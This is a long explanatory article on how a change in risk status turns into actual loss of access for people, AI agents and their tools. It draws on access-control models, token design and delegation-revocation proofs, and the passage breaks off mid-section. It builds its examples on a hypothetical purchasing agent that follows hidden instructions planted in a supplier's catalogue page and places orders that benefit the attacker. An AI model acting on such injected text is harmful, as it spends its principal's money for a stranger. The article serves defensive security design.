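# Does a Change in Risk Status Remove Access? Revoking Permissions of People, AI Agents and Their Tools

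## What must happen between a risk flag and the end of access

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who or what may read a file, spend money or change a record. Organisations set these permissions in advance, based on how far they trust the holder, and that judgement can become outdated. An employee may give notice, a piece of software may turn out to have a security flaw, or an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools) may start to follow instructions that a stranger planted in a web page. Someone then records a new risk status as a level, a label or a yes/no mark. Recording the status does not necessarily end access, because the status and the permission can be in different systems, and several things have to happen before a change in the status affects the permission.

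In a hypothetical company, an AI purchasing agent compares suppliers, places orders and pays invoices, making one tool call every three seconds (a tool is any function or outside service that an agent can call). At 09:20 it reads a supplier's catalogue page containing hidden instructions, and from then on some of its orders benefit whoever wrote the instructions. At 09:55 a monitoring program detects the unusual orders. At 10:00 an analyst changes the agent's rating in the risk register from low to high.

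Setting a risk flag changes one field in one database. The new value still has to reach the systems that decide on access. Those systems may have stored earlier decisions, and the agent may hold a valid token that nobody will recheck before it expires. Orders that the agent has already sent may be waiting in a supplier's queue. Access has ended only when none of these stored decisions, tokens or orders can still take effect.

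### The terms

Authentication establishes who is calling. The *Glossary* in the digital-identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the process by which a claimant proves control of an authenticator, such as a password or a key, that belongs to an account. Authorisation concerns what the caller may do, and NIST defines it as the access privileges of "a user, program, or process", or the act of granting them. NIST defines a session as a continuing interaction that begins with an authentication and ends with a termination event. It wrote the session definition for human subscribers, but the definition fits agents well enough.

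A permission is the recorded right of a subject to perform an operation on a resource, and a credential is the token, key or certificate that the subject presents to use that right. The most common credential below is the access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes it as "a string representing an access authorization issued to the client". The IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft successor to that standard, specifies that a token has a scope (what it can be used for) and a lifetime. Expiry is the end of that lifetime, and revocation ends a permission or credential before then.

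NIST's entry on *role-based access control (RBAC)* describes permissions as attached to roles rather than individual identities. In attribute-based access control, the system checks attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against a policy, according to Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues (2014) in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*.

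The choice affects what happens at 10:00. If the purchasing agent holds the role "buyer", a "high" rating in the risk register does not change its access until a person or a program removes the role. An attribute-based rule can refuse payments when risk status is high, so the new rating takes effect at the next decision, provided that it has arrived and is correct. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn that attribute-based decisions are only as good as the capture of the attributes, which for an agent may come from the model that the rule is meant to govern.

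### Flags and gates

A flag is a recorded warning that other components may read, but it blocks nothing by itself. A gate is a component that every request must go through, and it can refuse any request.

Factory maintenance has a physical version of the difference between a risk flag and the end of access. A worker who services a machine can put a lock on its power switch or hang a tag there. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout eTool*, a training page from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, says employers must teach that tags are "essentially warning devices" without the physical restraint of a lock, that nobody may bypass or ignore them, and that they may create a false sense of security. Tags need a rule against ignoring them because they don't physically stop anyone from turning the machine on.

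A risk flag enforces separation when the flagged subject cannot reach the resource even if nobody acts on the flag. Suppose that the analyst at the invented company goes to lunch straight after 10:00 and nobody reads the alert. If the 12:10 order still goes through on a freshly renewed token, the flag does not enforce separation. To stop that order, a gate must check the risk status and refuse access when it is "high". Every request to the payment service must pass through that gate, including requests made with the key that an engineer once pasted into a script. Security engineers call this complete mediation. The agent must also be unable to edit its own status.

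Telling the agent to stop does not meet the test. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt, a system message or an alignment policy cannot serve as an enforcement point, because the model only proposes an action and something independent of it has to permit or deny the call. They grant that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, leaving fewer to block. Logging also fails as prevention, because it helps an auditor only after the money has gone. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) gives a bound showing that better detection adds no security if a controller logs warnings but never acts on them.

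Some flags are deliberately advisory. They cause harm when people assume they block access, but blocking on every suspicion stops a good deal of legitimate work and may push an agent to look for another unsafe route to the same goal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore suggests warnings for early signs and hard blocking for violations that are both severe and nearly certain. It cites ProbGuard, a monitor that estimates risk from past runs, which cut unsafe behaviour in household tasks by about 65% while agents still completed 80% of their tasks. The survey found no study that compared this trade-off with hard enforcement on the same tasks, so setting the threshold is still largely a matter of judgement.

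### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the change in actual risk to the last effect that the subject can still cause. It is a sum:

exposure window = detection + recording + propagation + remaining credential life + in-flight work

In-flight work is work that started before the revocation and has not yet reached its commit point, the moment after which nobody can withhold the action. The following sum uses invented figures for the purchasing agent.

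| Delay | From | To | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 09:20 | 09:55 | 35 |
| Recording | 09:55 | 10:00 | 5 |
| Propagation | 10:00 | 10:05 | 5 |
| Remaining credential life | 10:05 | 11:05 | 60 |
| In-flight work | 11:05 | 11:35 | 30 |
| Total | 09:20 | 11:35 | 135 |

The sixty minutes are a worst case. The company's token service issues tokens that last an hour, and it still holds the old risk status until 10:05. If the agent renews its token a second before 10:05, the new one works until 11:05, because the purchasing system checks only that the token is genuine and unexpired. That is 65 minutes, or 3,900 seconds, after the flag at 10:00, so at one call every three seconds the agent can make 1,300 more calls. If it had last renewed at 09:30, it would lose access at 10:30, after 600 calls. If renewal times are random, the average is 700 calls.

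Another 800 calls took place between 09:20 and 10:00, before anyone had recorded anything.

Parakhin (2026) centres his analysis in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* on the number of unauthorised operations, which he calculates by multiplying the agent's speed by the life of its credential. With a stale one-minute credential, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 requests, while a system that runs 10,000 operations a second can run 600,000. Parakhin, who works at the identity-management company Okta, compares a token to the copy of a memory value that a processor keeps in its cache. The copy saves a trip to main memory, but it is wrong as soon as another processor writes a new value. A token is likewise a copy of a permission as it stood when the service issued it, and a later revocation does not update that copy.

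### Which remedy shortens which delay

The table below keeps the invented company's figures and changes one thing at a time.

| Remedy | Delay it shortens | Most calls after the flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,300 |
| Faster monitoring | Detection | 1,300 |
| Monitor writes the new status without waiting for an analyst | Recording | 1,300 |
| Register sends the new status to the token service at once | Propagation | 1,200 |
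| Tokens that last five minutes | Remaining credential life | 200 |
| Tokens that last 50 calls | Remaining credential life | 150 |
| Gate looks up risk status at every call, in a copy up to five minutes old | Remaining credential life | 100 |
| Register sends the new status at once to a gate that checks every call | Propagation and remaining credential life | Close to 0 |

Faster detection helps by raising the flag sooner, which prevents some of the 800 calls made before it, but it does not reduce the 1,300 that follow it. Immediate notice also does little if it goes to the wrong place. A message to the token service prevents the next renewal but leaves the current token working, while the same message to the gate in front of the payment system can make that token useless within seconds. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports an average delay of 2.6 seconds in a test of one such gate,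 which checked for updates every five seconds.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that a token is extremely hard or impossible to revoke if it contains everything its receiver needs to validate it. The receiver can check with a status service instead, but this adds a network step to each transaction. Under one of the paper's schemes, the wait also grows with the number of agents the permission has passed through. Parakhin adds that if the authority waits for every holder to confirm a revocation, a single offline agent can make the process hang or fail open.

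He prefers the token that lasts a fixed number of calls. He simulated an agent that runs 100 operations per clock tick. After revocation, a credential that lasted 60 ticks allowed 6,000 operations, checking on use allowed 2,400, immediate notice with a five-tick network delay allowed 500, and a 50-operation credential allowed 50. These results follow from the settings (100 times 60, 100 times 5), and most did not vary between runs, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about deployed systems. The 120-fold advantage over timed credentials also depends heavily on the settings. At that speed, a credential that lasted half a tick would also have allowed only 50 operations. The benefit of a call limit is that the bound stays the same when the agent speeds up.

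His proof also assumes that the authority already has the revocation when the agent asks for more. In the invented company, the authority does not receive it until 10:05, so the table shows 150 calls instead of 50.

### Work already under way

The last term of the sum is the hardest to shorten because it depends partly on systems that other people run. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the effect of a revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed. Revoking access to a data source blocks future reads, but data that the agent has already stored need separate controls. Once the agent has submitted a request, stopping it requires the cooperation of the service that carries it out. Information that has reached its recipient cannot be taken back.

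When a company revokes an agent's permission, it may not know whether the agent's last action succeeded. Suppose the agent sends an order, the connection times out, and the company then revokes the agent's permission. The revocation prevents a second attempt but does not show whether the first one succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the item as possibly bought until the supplier confirms whether it was.

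A task can also continue to have effects after it appears to have stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a controller that receives a successful cancellation, revokes the first token and detects that the local process has exited. All three observations are correct, but the task had already put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with a provider, and a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase. Killing the worker isn't a solution if it also serves another, properly authorised job.

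One remedy is to delay each action for longer than a revocation needs to take effect. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identities that uses a blockchain (a shared ledger that grows block by block), gives the example of a $50,000 trade that must wait 64 blocks. The agent's owner revokes its trading rights at block 5. The revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so it is in force by about block 25 and the trade fails. If the owner waited until block 50, the revocation might be too late, because it would not become final until about block 70, after the 64-block wait ends.

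For the purchasing agent, a 30-minute hold with a fresh check of risk status at the end would stop every order placed from 09:35 onwards, since those orders would be checked at 10:05 or later. The agent could still make its 1,300 calls, but none of the orders among them would commit. The hold would also delay every legitimate order by half an hour, and it would not protect data that the agent reads.

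The supplier may also have legal protection. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not its ostensible authority. A company that has presented the agent as authorised stays bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. Until the supplier receives that notice, the company may therefore have to pay for an order that its own systems prohibit.

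### Whose status changed, and what to do about it

A risk flag may apply to a person, an agent or tool, or a whole AI model, and the company has to look in different places for each one's permissions.

A person has accounts and sessions, perhaps on several devices, and may also have agents acting under her authority. Blocking her login does not necessarily stop them.

There are more reasons to revoke an agent's access than a departing employee's. Surapani and colleagues list several, including the end of a task, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential, a poisoned memory and an abnormal pattern of calls. An agent's tools can also change when the agent itself has not. If a tool server rewrites its descriptions, or an agent approved to read a calendar gains access to payments, the agent can do more than anyone approved, even though no one has deployed new code.

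A risk flag on a model is harder to act on. Permissions belong to identities, and tasks that share a model can differ in identity and in what they may do, as Zhou and Zhang note. If the company learns that a model has a dangerous flaw, it has to find every agent that runs on that model before it can revoke anything. It can look them up if it has an inventory that records the model behind each agent. Otherwise, the search adds to the propagation delay.

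The response can be to reduce, suspend or remove access. Reduction might cut the agent's spending limit, or let it read prices but not place orders. This still revokes part of the agent's access, and an old token with the old scope keeps working until it expires or a gate refuses it. Suspension stops all access but allows it to be restored. Removal is permanent and must include any credentials the agent passed on to others. Surapani and colleagues recommend four recorded states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that nobody confuses revoking an agent with deleting it and the audit records survive.

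The choice of response also affects the delays. If the analyst suspends the agent on a false alarm at 10:00, she can restore it at 10:20, and the company has lost twenty minutes of purchasing. If her only option is removal, she may well want to be surer first, which lengthens the recording delay.

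## What formal access-control models say about changing labels

A formal access-control model describes a computer system as subjects (people or running programs), objects such as files, and rules for which subject may use which object. Many models also give every subject and object a label, such as a security level. If an organisation treats risk status as a label, raising an agent's risk status changes its label. The model then needs a rule for files that the agent already has open, and the early models had conflicting rules for this.

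### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed building these shared systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He required that nobody be able to tamper with the checking mechanism, that every access invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

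Anderson used the HIS 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system to show how a product fails these conditions. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of that system ran with the check suspended, so some accesses did not invoke the mechanism. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would make the mechanism far too large to test completely, since the system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken into the operating system several times.

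AI agents have a similar weakness. A company may check every tool call its agent framework makes, but the tools can start processes and send web requests that the framework never handles. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that put the check below the framework. ceLLMate intercepts the browser's web requests, and AgentBound confines the processes that run tool servers.

The reference monitor also depends on things outside it. Anderson assumed that the system had correctly identified every user, that someone protected the machines and communication lines, and that the hardware worked. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), he expected authorisations to change frequently, so he thought the protected core would probably include the programs that maintain them. A risk register that feeds a gate belongs in that core too. If anyone with a dashboard login can edit the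 register, the gate is not tamper-proof, however well its own code is protected.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called Anderson's second condition complete mediation and extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, they wrote, "such remembered results must be systematically updated". Open files and access tokens are both remembered results of this kind.

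They left open whether access should always be revoked immediately. If an owner realises that a file contains sensitive data, letting a current reader finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the reader off may cause severe disruption.

Two of their other observations apply to risk status. Whether a user called O'Hara can reach a file also depends on whether he can change the file's access list, or change who may change it. Similarly, an agent that cannot edit its own risk rating may still be able to edit the list of people who can. They also recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion, because a faulty exclusion rule tends to let people in unnoticed. The exclusion rule "refuse if risk is high" lets an agent through when its rating is missing, whereas "allow if a current rating exists and is low" refuses it.

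### An open file in the Bell–LaPadula model

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the best-known formal model of military secrecy. McLean, in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), sets out its later form. Leaving aside how files sit in directories, a state of the system has three parts:

- b, the set of accesses now open, each written as (subject, object, mode)
- M, a table of the modes in which each subject may use each object
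- f, the levels: a clearance for each subject, a current level no higher than that clearance, and a classification for each object

A state is secure if every open access passes three tests. First, a subject can read an object only if its clearance is at least as high as the object's classification. Second, an ordinary subject can read only objects at or below its current level and append only to objects at or above it (the mode called "write" includes reading, so it requires equal levels). This second test is meant to stop a program from reading secrets and copying them into a file that less trusted people can read. Third, the access matrix M must list the access.

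The model includes a rule for revocation. McLean restates the theorems under which a system stays secure, and they require each change of state to add no access that breaks the tests and to remove any open access that would break them afterwards. With an asterisk for the state after the change:

if (s, o, x) is in b but fails the tests under f*, then (s, o, x) is not in b*

The same applies when someone withdraws a permission. *A Discussion Of Formal Models* (Knowles, 1985) describes the operation that removes an entry from M and any matching access from b in the same step, so the subject loses access to the file even if it still has it open.

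Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, added the current level to shorten routine access checks. Before that, when a subject asked to open a file, the system had to compare it with every other file the subject had open. With a current level, the system makes one comparison for each request and checks all the open files only when the subject changes its level, which Bell expected to happen much less often. This works only if the system that changes a label can find all the accesses that depended on it.

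For example, in a system with two levels, High and Low, agent P has High clearance and has High file F open for reading. P reads one record every three seconds and will close the file at 10:10. At 10:00 an analyst orders P's clearance reduced to Low.

| Treatment of the label change | Records P reads after 10:00 | Can P reopen F at 10:11? |
|---|---|---|
| No label changes while the system runs | 200 | Yes |
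| The change waits until P has closed F | 200 | No |
| The change closes F in the same step | 0 | No |
| The change is immediate, but the system checks labels only when a program opens a file | 200 | No |

The behavior in the last row breaks the Bell–LaPadula rules, but Unix-like systems normally handle file permissions this way. An administrator who looks up P's clearance at 10:05 sees "Low" while P is still reading.

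### Tranquility

The first three rows correspond to versions of the tranquility principle, which limits when labels may change. In Young's *Tranquility and BLP*, strong tranquility means that subjects and objects keep their labels for the lifetime of the system. Weak tranquility allows changes that do not violate the security policy, according to the wiki Open Measure. It is useful because a process can start at a low level and rise only when it needs something more sensitive, even if its owner has a high clearance. Both "wait until P closes F" and "close F now" satisfy weak tranquility, although they differ by 200 records.

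Strong tranquility forbids label changes, which guarantees that no open access becomes invalid. It is therefore no use for a risk status that is supposed to change.

McLean showed why some rule about label changes is necessary. His System Z starts in a secure state and has one operation. When a subject requests access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in M and opens the access. Each state passes all three tests, even though any subject can read any object.

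According to Open Measure, Bell replied that System Z cheats because changing labels isn't a valid operation in the model. McLean's argument is more convincing. He points out that the original text never mentions tranquility and that a rule in Bell and LaPadula's own version for the Multics operating system violates it. Knowles also lists operations for changing the levels of subjects and objects among the model's eight rules. McLean thought a model without such changes would be too restrictive to be practical.

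A risk register can fail in the same way. Suppose a support script resets an agent's rating to "low" whenever the gate blocks a job. An auditor who compares open accesses with current ratings will never find a violation. The fault is in the resets, so the auditor has to examine who changed each rating and why.

McLean proposed judging each action as well as each state. Under his definition, a subject's clearance can change only if none of its open accesses conflicts with the new clearance, and nothing else may change in the same step. This excludes System Z, but for a flagged agent it gives the result in the second row of the table, so the agent can postpone its demotion by keeping a conflicting file open. If the controller closes the file and then lowers the clearance, the agent may reopen the file in between because its old clearance is still valid. To prevent this, the controller would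 have to suspend the agent before closing the file.

His conditions also don't specify who may change a label. Taken literally, they let a program lower the level of a closed file in one step and read it in the next. The Multics developers restricted this by procedure. According to *Multics Design Document MDD-002*, an object's label stays fixed unless someone with special privilege changes it or the object is returned to the system. Returning a storage volume means clearing it, and returning most other objects means deleting them.

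### Lowering an agent's level can leak what it has read

Lecture slides from Purdue University give an example in which no file is open when the level changes. A High subject reads a High file, closes it, drops its current level to Low and writes to a Low file. Every state is secure, but the secret is now in a file that Low users can read. The slides' remedy is to forbid subjects either to change level at all or to drop below the highest level they have read so far.

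That remedy conflicts with the analyst's order at 10:00. The order lowers P's clearance to Low, so P's current level must fall too, because it can never exceed the clearance. P can no longer open High files, but it can now write to Low ones while the High records are still in its memory, which is arguably worse.

In a secrecy model, then, lowering a process's clearance in response to suspicion is safe only if the controller also ends the process or erases its memory. For an AI agent, that memory includes the conversation so far, any notes it has saved and any files it has derived from the secret. Alternatively, the company can keep risk status separate from clearance and have a high risk rating block both reading and writing.

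### The low-water-mark rule

Integrity models reverse the problem. They protect trusted data from untrusted sources, so a lower level means less power to alter things. Kenneth Biba described the low-water-mark rule in his work on integrity in 1977. When a subject reads an object, the subject's integrity level i changes as follows:

new i(subject) = the lower of i(subject) and i(object)

The subject can modify only objects at or below its own level. If it reads something untrusted, it can no longer alter anything trusted. Timothy Fraser's LOMAC, published in 2000, applied this rule to Linux through a kernel module so that people could keep their existing programs.

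Under this rule, the purchasing agent would have dropped to a lower level at 09:20, when it read the poisoned catalogue page, because the page came from outside the company. If placing an order requires the trusted level, none of the orders among the 800 calls before the flag or the 1,300 after it would have gone through. The rule needs no detector or analyst because reading the page itself counts as the change in risk.

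It would have done the same if the catalogue had contained nothing deceptive. An agent that must read supplier pages before it can order would lose its right to order every time. This is the self-revocation problem, in which a program's own legitimate reading removes access that it still needs. The problem is worse when the program already has a trusted file open for writing, because the next write fails partway through the job and most programs are not written to handle that. If the system allows the write in order to prevent a crash, untrusted data can reach the trusted file.

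A designer can reduce the problem by having one process read untrusted material and another, which never sees that material, write the trusted file. Anything passed between the two processes then needs its own rule.

### Flask and permissions already in use

Flask, an operating-system architecture that Spencer, Smalley and colleagues published in 1999, deals directly with decisions that a system has already stored. A security server makes the policy decisions. Separate components called object managers control files, memory and other resources. They request decisions from the server and cache the answers.

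Emptying that cache is not enough, because once a file server has allowed an access, the permission may remain in an open file, in memory that a program can now use directly, or in a partly completed operation. Spencer and colleagues required object managers to find and withdraw these permissions too.

In the protocol, the security server first notifies the object managers that the policy has changed. Each object manager then updates its cache and the permissions it has already put to use, and confirms to the server that it has finished. The change is complete only after the confirmations arrive. Sequence numbers prevent a delayed, older decision from overwriting a newer one.

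In the invented company, this would mean that the risk register shows "access revoked" only after the payment service, the file store and the purchasing system have each confirmed it. Until then, the register would show "revocation pending", and an analyst could see which system was late. The drawback, which Parakhin raised, is that a single offline component can hold up the whole process. Flask's components ran within one operating system, where a component is much less likely to fail to respond. A networked version needs a deadline after which the gate refuses the subject even if some components haven't confirmed.

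### Checks that continue during use

Park and Sandhu's usage-control model, UCON (2004), includes continuing checks in its definition of access. A decision can depend on attributes of the subject and object, actions the subject must perform, and conditions in the environment. The system can decide before use begins, during use, or both. Attributes are mutable, meaning that use can change them. For example, a payment can reduce a budget, and reading an untrusted page can raise a risk score.

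Let r(t) be an agent's risk level at time t, and θ the threshold for a given action. Access that begins at time t₀ needs two rules:

start is allowed only if r(t₀) < θ

access must stop at T, the first time after t₀ at which r(t) ≥ θ

Many systems implement only the start rule. That works for actions that finish almost at once, provided that the gate checks every new request. It fails for a database connection or data stream that stays open for hours, because there may be no new request to refuse. A system with only the stop rule would briefly admit a high-risk agent before removing it, so a system should use both rules.

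If a new risk level takes d seconds to reach a real gate, the gate re-evaluates access every p seconds, and closing access takes e seconds, then access ends no later than T + d + p + e. With delays of 2, 10 and 1 seconds, access ends at most 13 seconds after T. An agent that makes a call every three seconds can make at most five calls in that time. If r(t) is an analyst's rating, detection and recording add further delays.

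Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose a threshold of this sort for AI agents. They argue that agents typically receive fixed permissions after a single check, while their trustworthiness varies with what they read. An action would go ahead only if

(trust in the agent's beliefs × trust in its intentions) ÷ risk of the action ≥ θ

They use two thresholds. Above the higher one the agent acts alone, between the two it must ask a person, and below the lower one the system refuses.

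Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 1.5 and both trust scores start at 0.9, so their product is 0.81. Looking up a price has a risk of 0.2 and paying an invoice has a risk of 0.5. Dividing 0.81 by each risk gives ratios of about 4.1 and 1.6, so the agent can do both alone. After it reads an unknown web page, trust in its beliefs falls to 0.3, and the ratios fall to about 1.4 and 0.5. A person must now approve the price lookup, and the gate blocks the payment.

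The formula is appealing because one change in trust affects dangerous actions more than harmless ones. Its weak point is the numbers, because a system that cannot tell a poisoned page from a legitimate one has no basis for entering 0.3 rather than 0.9.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt something outside its permissions. They construct an agent that attempts a forbidden deletion only if some other program eventually halts. Predicting the agent's behaviour would then solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible. But a gate can refuse the deletion when the agent attempts it, without having predicted it, so their conclusion that static access control cannot govern agents goes too far. Misuse of a permission that the agent legitimately holds is harder to prevent. In their example, an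 agent with permission to read e-mail might use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, and a gate that checks only the permission would allow both.

### Labels on what an agent has read

One response is to attach labels to the data and use the labels to restrict later actions. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early example, ADEPT, which recorded the classification of everything used to create a file and gave the file the highest of those classifications.

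CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses data labels to control an AI agent's tool calls. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material, such as web pages, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks that record against a policy before each tool call.

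For the purchasing agent, the program might fetch three catalogues, extract the prices, and order from the cheapest supplier. Hidden instructions in a catalogue cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the program never read them. They could still supply a false bank account number, but a policy can block any payment to an account number that came from a web page. The guarantee does not make the extracted information true, so a supplier that lies about its price may still win the order.

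Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents using the CaMeL defence completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking jobs for testing attacks on agents, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. That loss is modest, but the figure depends on the models of 2025 and on tasks whose steps an agent can mostly plan before it reads anything. Zhou and Zhang note that agents often discover what they need only after examining intermediate results, and such work fits a fixed program less well.

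Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, is closer to the low-water-mark rule. It tracks the labels of the information in the agent's context, the text the model uses to choose its next action. Once untrusted text enters the context, the policy can forbid consequential tool calls. To avoid self-revocation, FIDES can store an untrusted result in a variable that the planning model refers to by name without reading it. A separate model can read the hidden text and return an answer in a restricted form, so the planner keeps its trusted status and the agent can continue to work.

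Both systems enforce their rules outside the language model, so persuading the model does not remove the restriction. Zhou and Zhang say the conditions on which such defences depend include accurate labels, correct tracking of where information came from and sound rules for releasing it. These defences also respond only to risk from what the agent has read. If an attacker steals the agent's key, or the company learns that its model has a flaw, no data label changes, so the company still needs a gate that checks the agent's risk status.

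### Assumptions that fail in deployed systems

In the Bell–LaPadula model, the set b lists every open access, so the rule for changing a label can find and remove those that conflict with the new label. Few companies have such a list for an AI agent, whose accesses may include tokens for outside services, connections that a tool opened, and copies of data.

The model also changes the label and closes the file in one indivisible step. Over a network, these changes require separate messages, and the agent can act between them. The model doesn't represent work in progress either, because an access is either in b or not. Stopping a queued order therefore requires another check at the commit point.

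Its table of permissions has one entry for each subject, object and mode, and doesn't record who granted the permission. If two managers give an agent the same permission and one withdraws it, the agent loses it even though the other manager hasn't withdrawn it. Systems with delegation therefore need to record each grant.

The levels in the model mainly restrict reading and writing. Knowles found it odd that a request to execute a program needs only an entry in M, with no comparison of levels. A tool call is often closer to execution than to reading, so an organisation that copied these rules could lower an agent's level without removing its right to run the payment tool.

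Bell exempted some trusted subjects from the rule against copying secrets downwards, provided someone had shown that they would not misuse the exemption. A developer might be able to show this for a small program with a fixed purpose. Shi and colleagues proved that no general method can do so for every agent, and an individual proof would be hard for a language model that takes new instructions from whatever it reads. Even so, companies often give agents the broad service accounts they once reserved for their own programs.

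## Proofs about revoking delegated permissions

Suppose a procurement manager at the invented company has permission to pay suppliers. She delegates it to the purchasing agent, which delegates it to a second agent that makes the payments. When the manager leaves, the company revokes her permission. Both agents should then lose theirs, because she was their only source for it.

Unlike the Bell–LaPadula table, a delegation graph records who granted each permission. Each person or agent is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first granted the permission to the second. In most of the proofs below, a person or agent has the permission if at least one chain of arrows leads to them from the company, which is the root of the graph.

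The graph becomes a diamond if the manager also delegates to a stock agent, which reorders supplies and uses the same payment agent:

- company → manager → purchasing agent → payment agent
- company → manager → stock agent → payment agent

Cascading revocation takes the permission from one holder and from everyone further along the arrows. If the manager leaves and the company withdraws her grant, this is correct, because all three agents depended on her. But if she stays and withdraws only the purchasing agent's grant after the flag at 10:00, cascading removes too much. The payment agent loses its permission even though the stock agent still authorises it, and the company can't pay for its routine supplies.

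### Eight kinds of revocation

*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies revocations along three dimensions. Each dimension has two options, so there are eight kinds of revocation. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) restates these dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Do those to whom the holder passed the permission lose it too? | Local (no) or global (yes) |
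| Dominance | Does the holder also lose the same permission from other grantors? | Weak (no) or strong (yes, within limits) |
| Resilience | Does the revoker delete the grant or add a prohibition that overrides it? | Deletion or negative authorisation |

Cascading revocation is also called global revocation. If the manager instead revokes the purchasing agent's permission locally, the payment agent keeps the permission it received from that agent. Someone else then has to become the grantor of the payment agent's permission, or the chain of grants would no longer lead back to the company.

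Dominance matters when a holder has several grantors. Suppose the manager has also authorised the payment agent directly. A weak revocation removes only her grant, so the payment agent keeps the permission it got from the other two agents. A strong revocation also removes their grants, because both agents got their authority from her.

A strong revocation by the manager does not remove grants made by a grantor who is independent of her. A grantor is independent if some chain from the root reaches it without passing through the manager. If the company had authorised the stock agent directly, that agent's grant would survive. *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (2019) applies this definition to each permission separately, so the stock agent could be independent of the manager for reading prices but not for making payments.

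Deleting a grant is a weak choice when the agent's own risk status has risen. The agent may still hold the permission from an independent grantor, and anyone with the right to delegate can grant it again. A negative authorisation blocks the permission in both cases. A gate that refuses every request from a high-risk agent has the same effect, whatever grants the agent holds.

### Finding exactly who loses permission

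Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result of withdrawing one grant. Let G be the delegation graph, e the withdrawn grant, and reach(G) everyone that a chain from the root can reach. Then

those who lose permission = reach(G) minus reach(G without e)

These are the people and agents for whom every chain from the root included e. A program can find them by going through the graph twice, once with the grant and once without it. In the diamond, withdrawing the purchasing agent's grant removes only the purchasing agent.

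Cascading can also remove too little. If another company runs the payment agent, a cascade that covers only the first company's register doesn't reach it, so the agent keeps its permission even after its only chain from the root is gone.

Withdrawing several grants at once can cause another error. Suppose the purchasing agent and the stock agent both withdraw their grants to the payment agent. A program that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph finds each time that the payment agent still has the other grant, so it gets an empty list both times and revokes nothing. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, and combining the separate answers missed someone in about 21% of cases. A program avoids this error if it deletes the first grant from its graph before it checks the second.

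They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant. A plain cascade gave the correct result for 35.7% of the withdrawals. A cascade confined to one organisation was correct for 49.0%, and it missed someone in all 880 cases where the loss of permission should have crossed an organisational boundary. VERA's own method was correct every time, but it was bound to be, because it supplied the definition of a correct result.

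The authors wrote these workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how often the errors occur in practice. Some evidence on that comes from 47 graphs they extracted from 28 published LangGraph applications, 31 of which contained a component with more than one parent. But the graphs show the order in which components run, and a company might not grant permissions along the same paths.

VERA assumes that any one grant is enough. If the company required both the purchasing agent and the stock agent to authorise the payment agent, losing either grant should end the payment agent's permission, and a plain cascade would be correct for the diamond.

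The method is also wrong when the holder itself is high-risk. If the payment agent becomes high-risk and the company withdraws one of its two grants, VERA correctly reports that the agent keeps its permission. Liu and colleagues recommend revoking everything an agent holds in cases such as a stolen key. A risk register should therefore record whether a flag concerns the agent itself or one of its grantors, because the two require different revocations.

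### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

Many companies review access by listing who can do what. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a list doesn't contain enough information to decide what should happen after a revocation.

In the paper's opening example, an agent schedules a data export, and the organisation revokes the permission of the agent's manager before the export runs. In one version, the agent's permission came only through the manager, so the export must not go ahead. In the other, the organisation had also authorised the agent directly, so the export may go ahead. Before the revocation, the same people and agents have permission in both versions, and a complete table of who can reach whom through chains of grants is also identical, so this information is not enough to determine whether the export is allowed afterwards.

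Choi and colleagues define the information that a system has to keep. Let h be a history of grants, revocations and uses, and let z be any sequence of later ones. The residual authorisation state of h is

ρ(h) = the set of all z for which h followed by z is valid throughout

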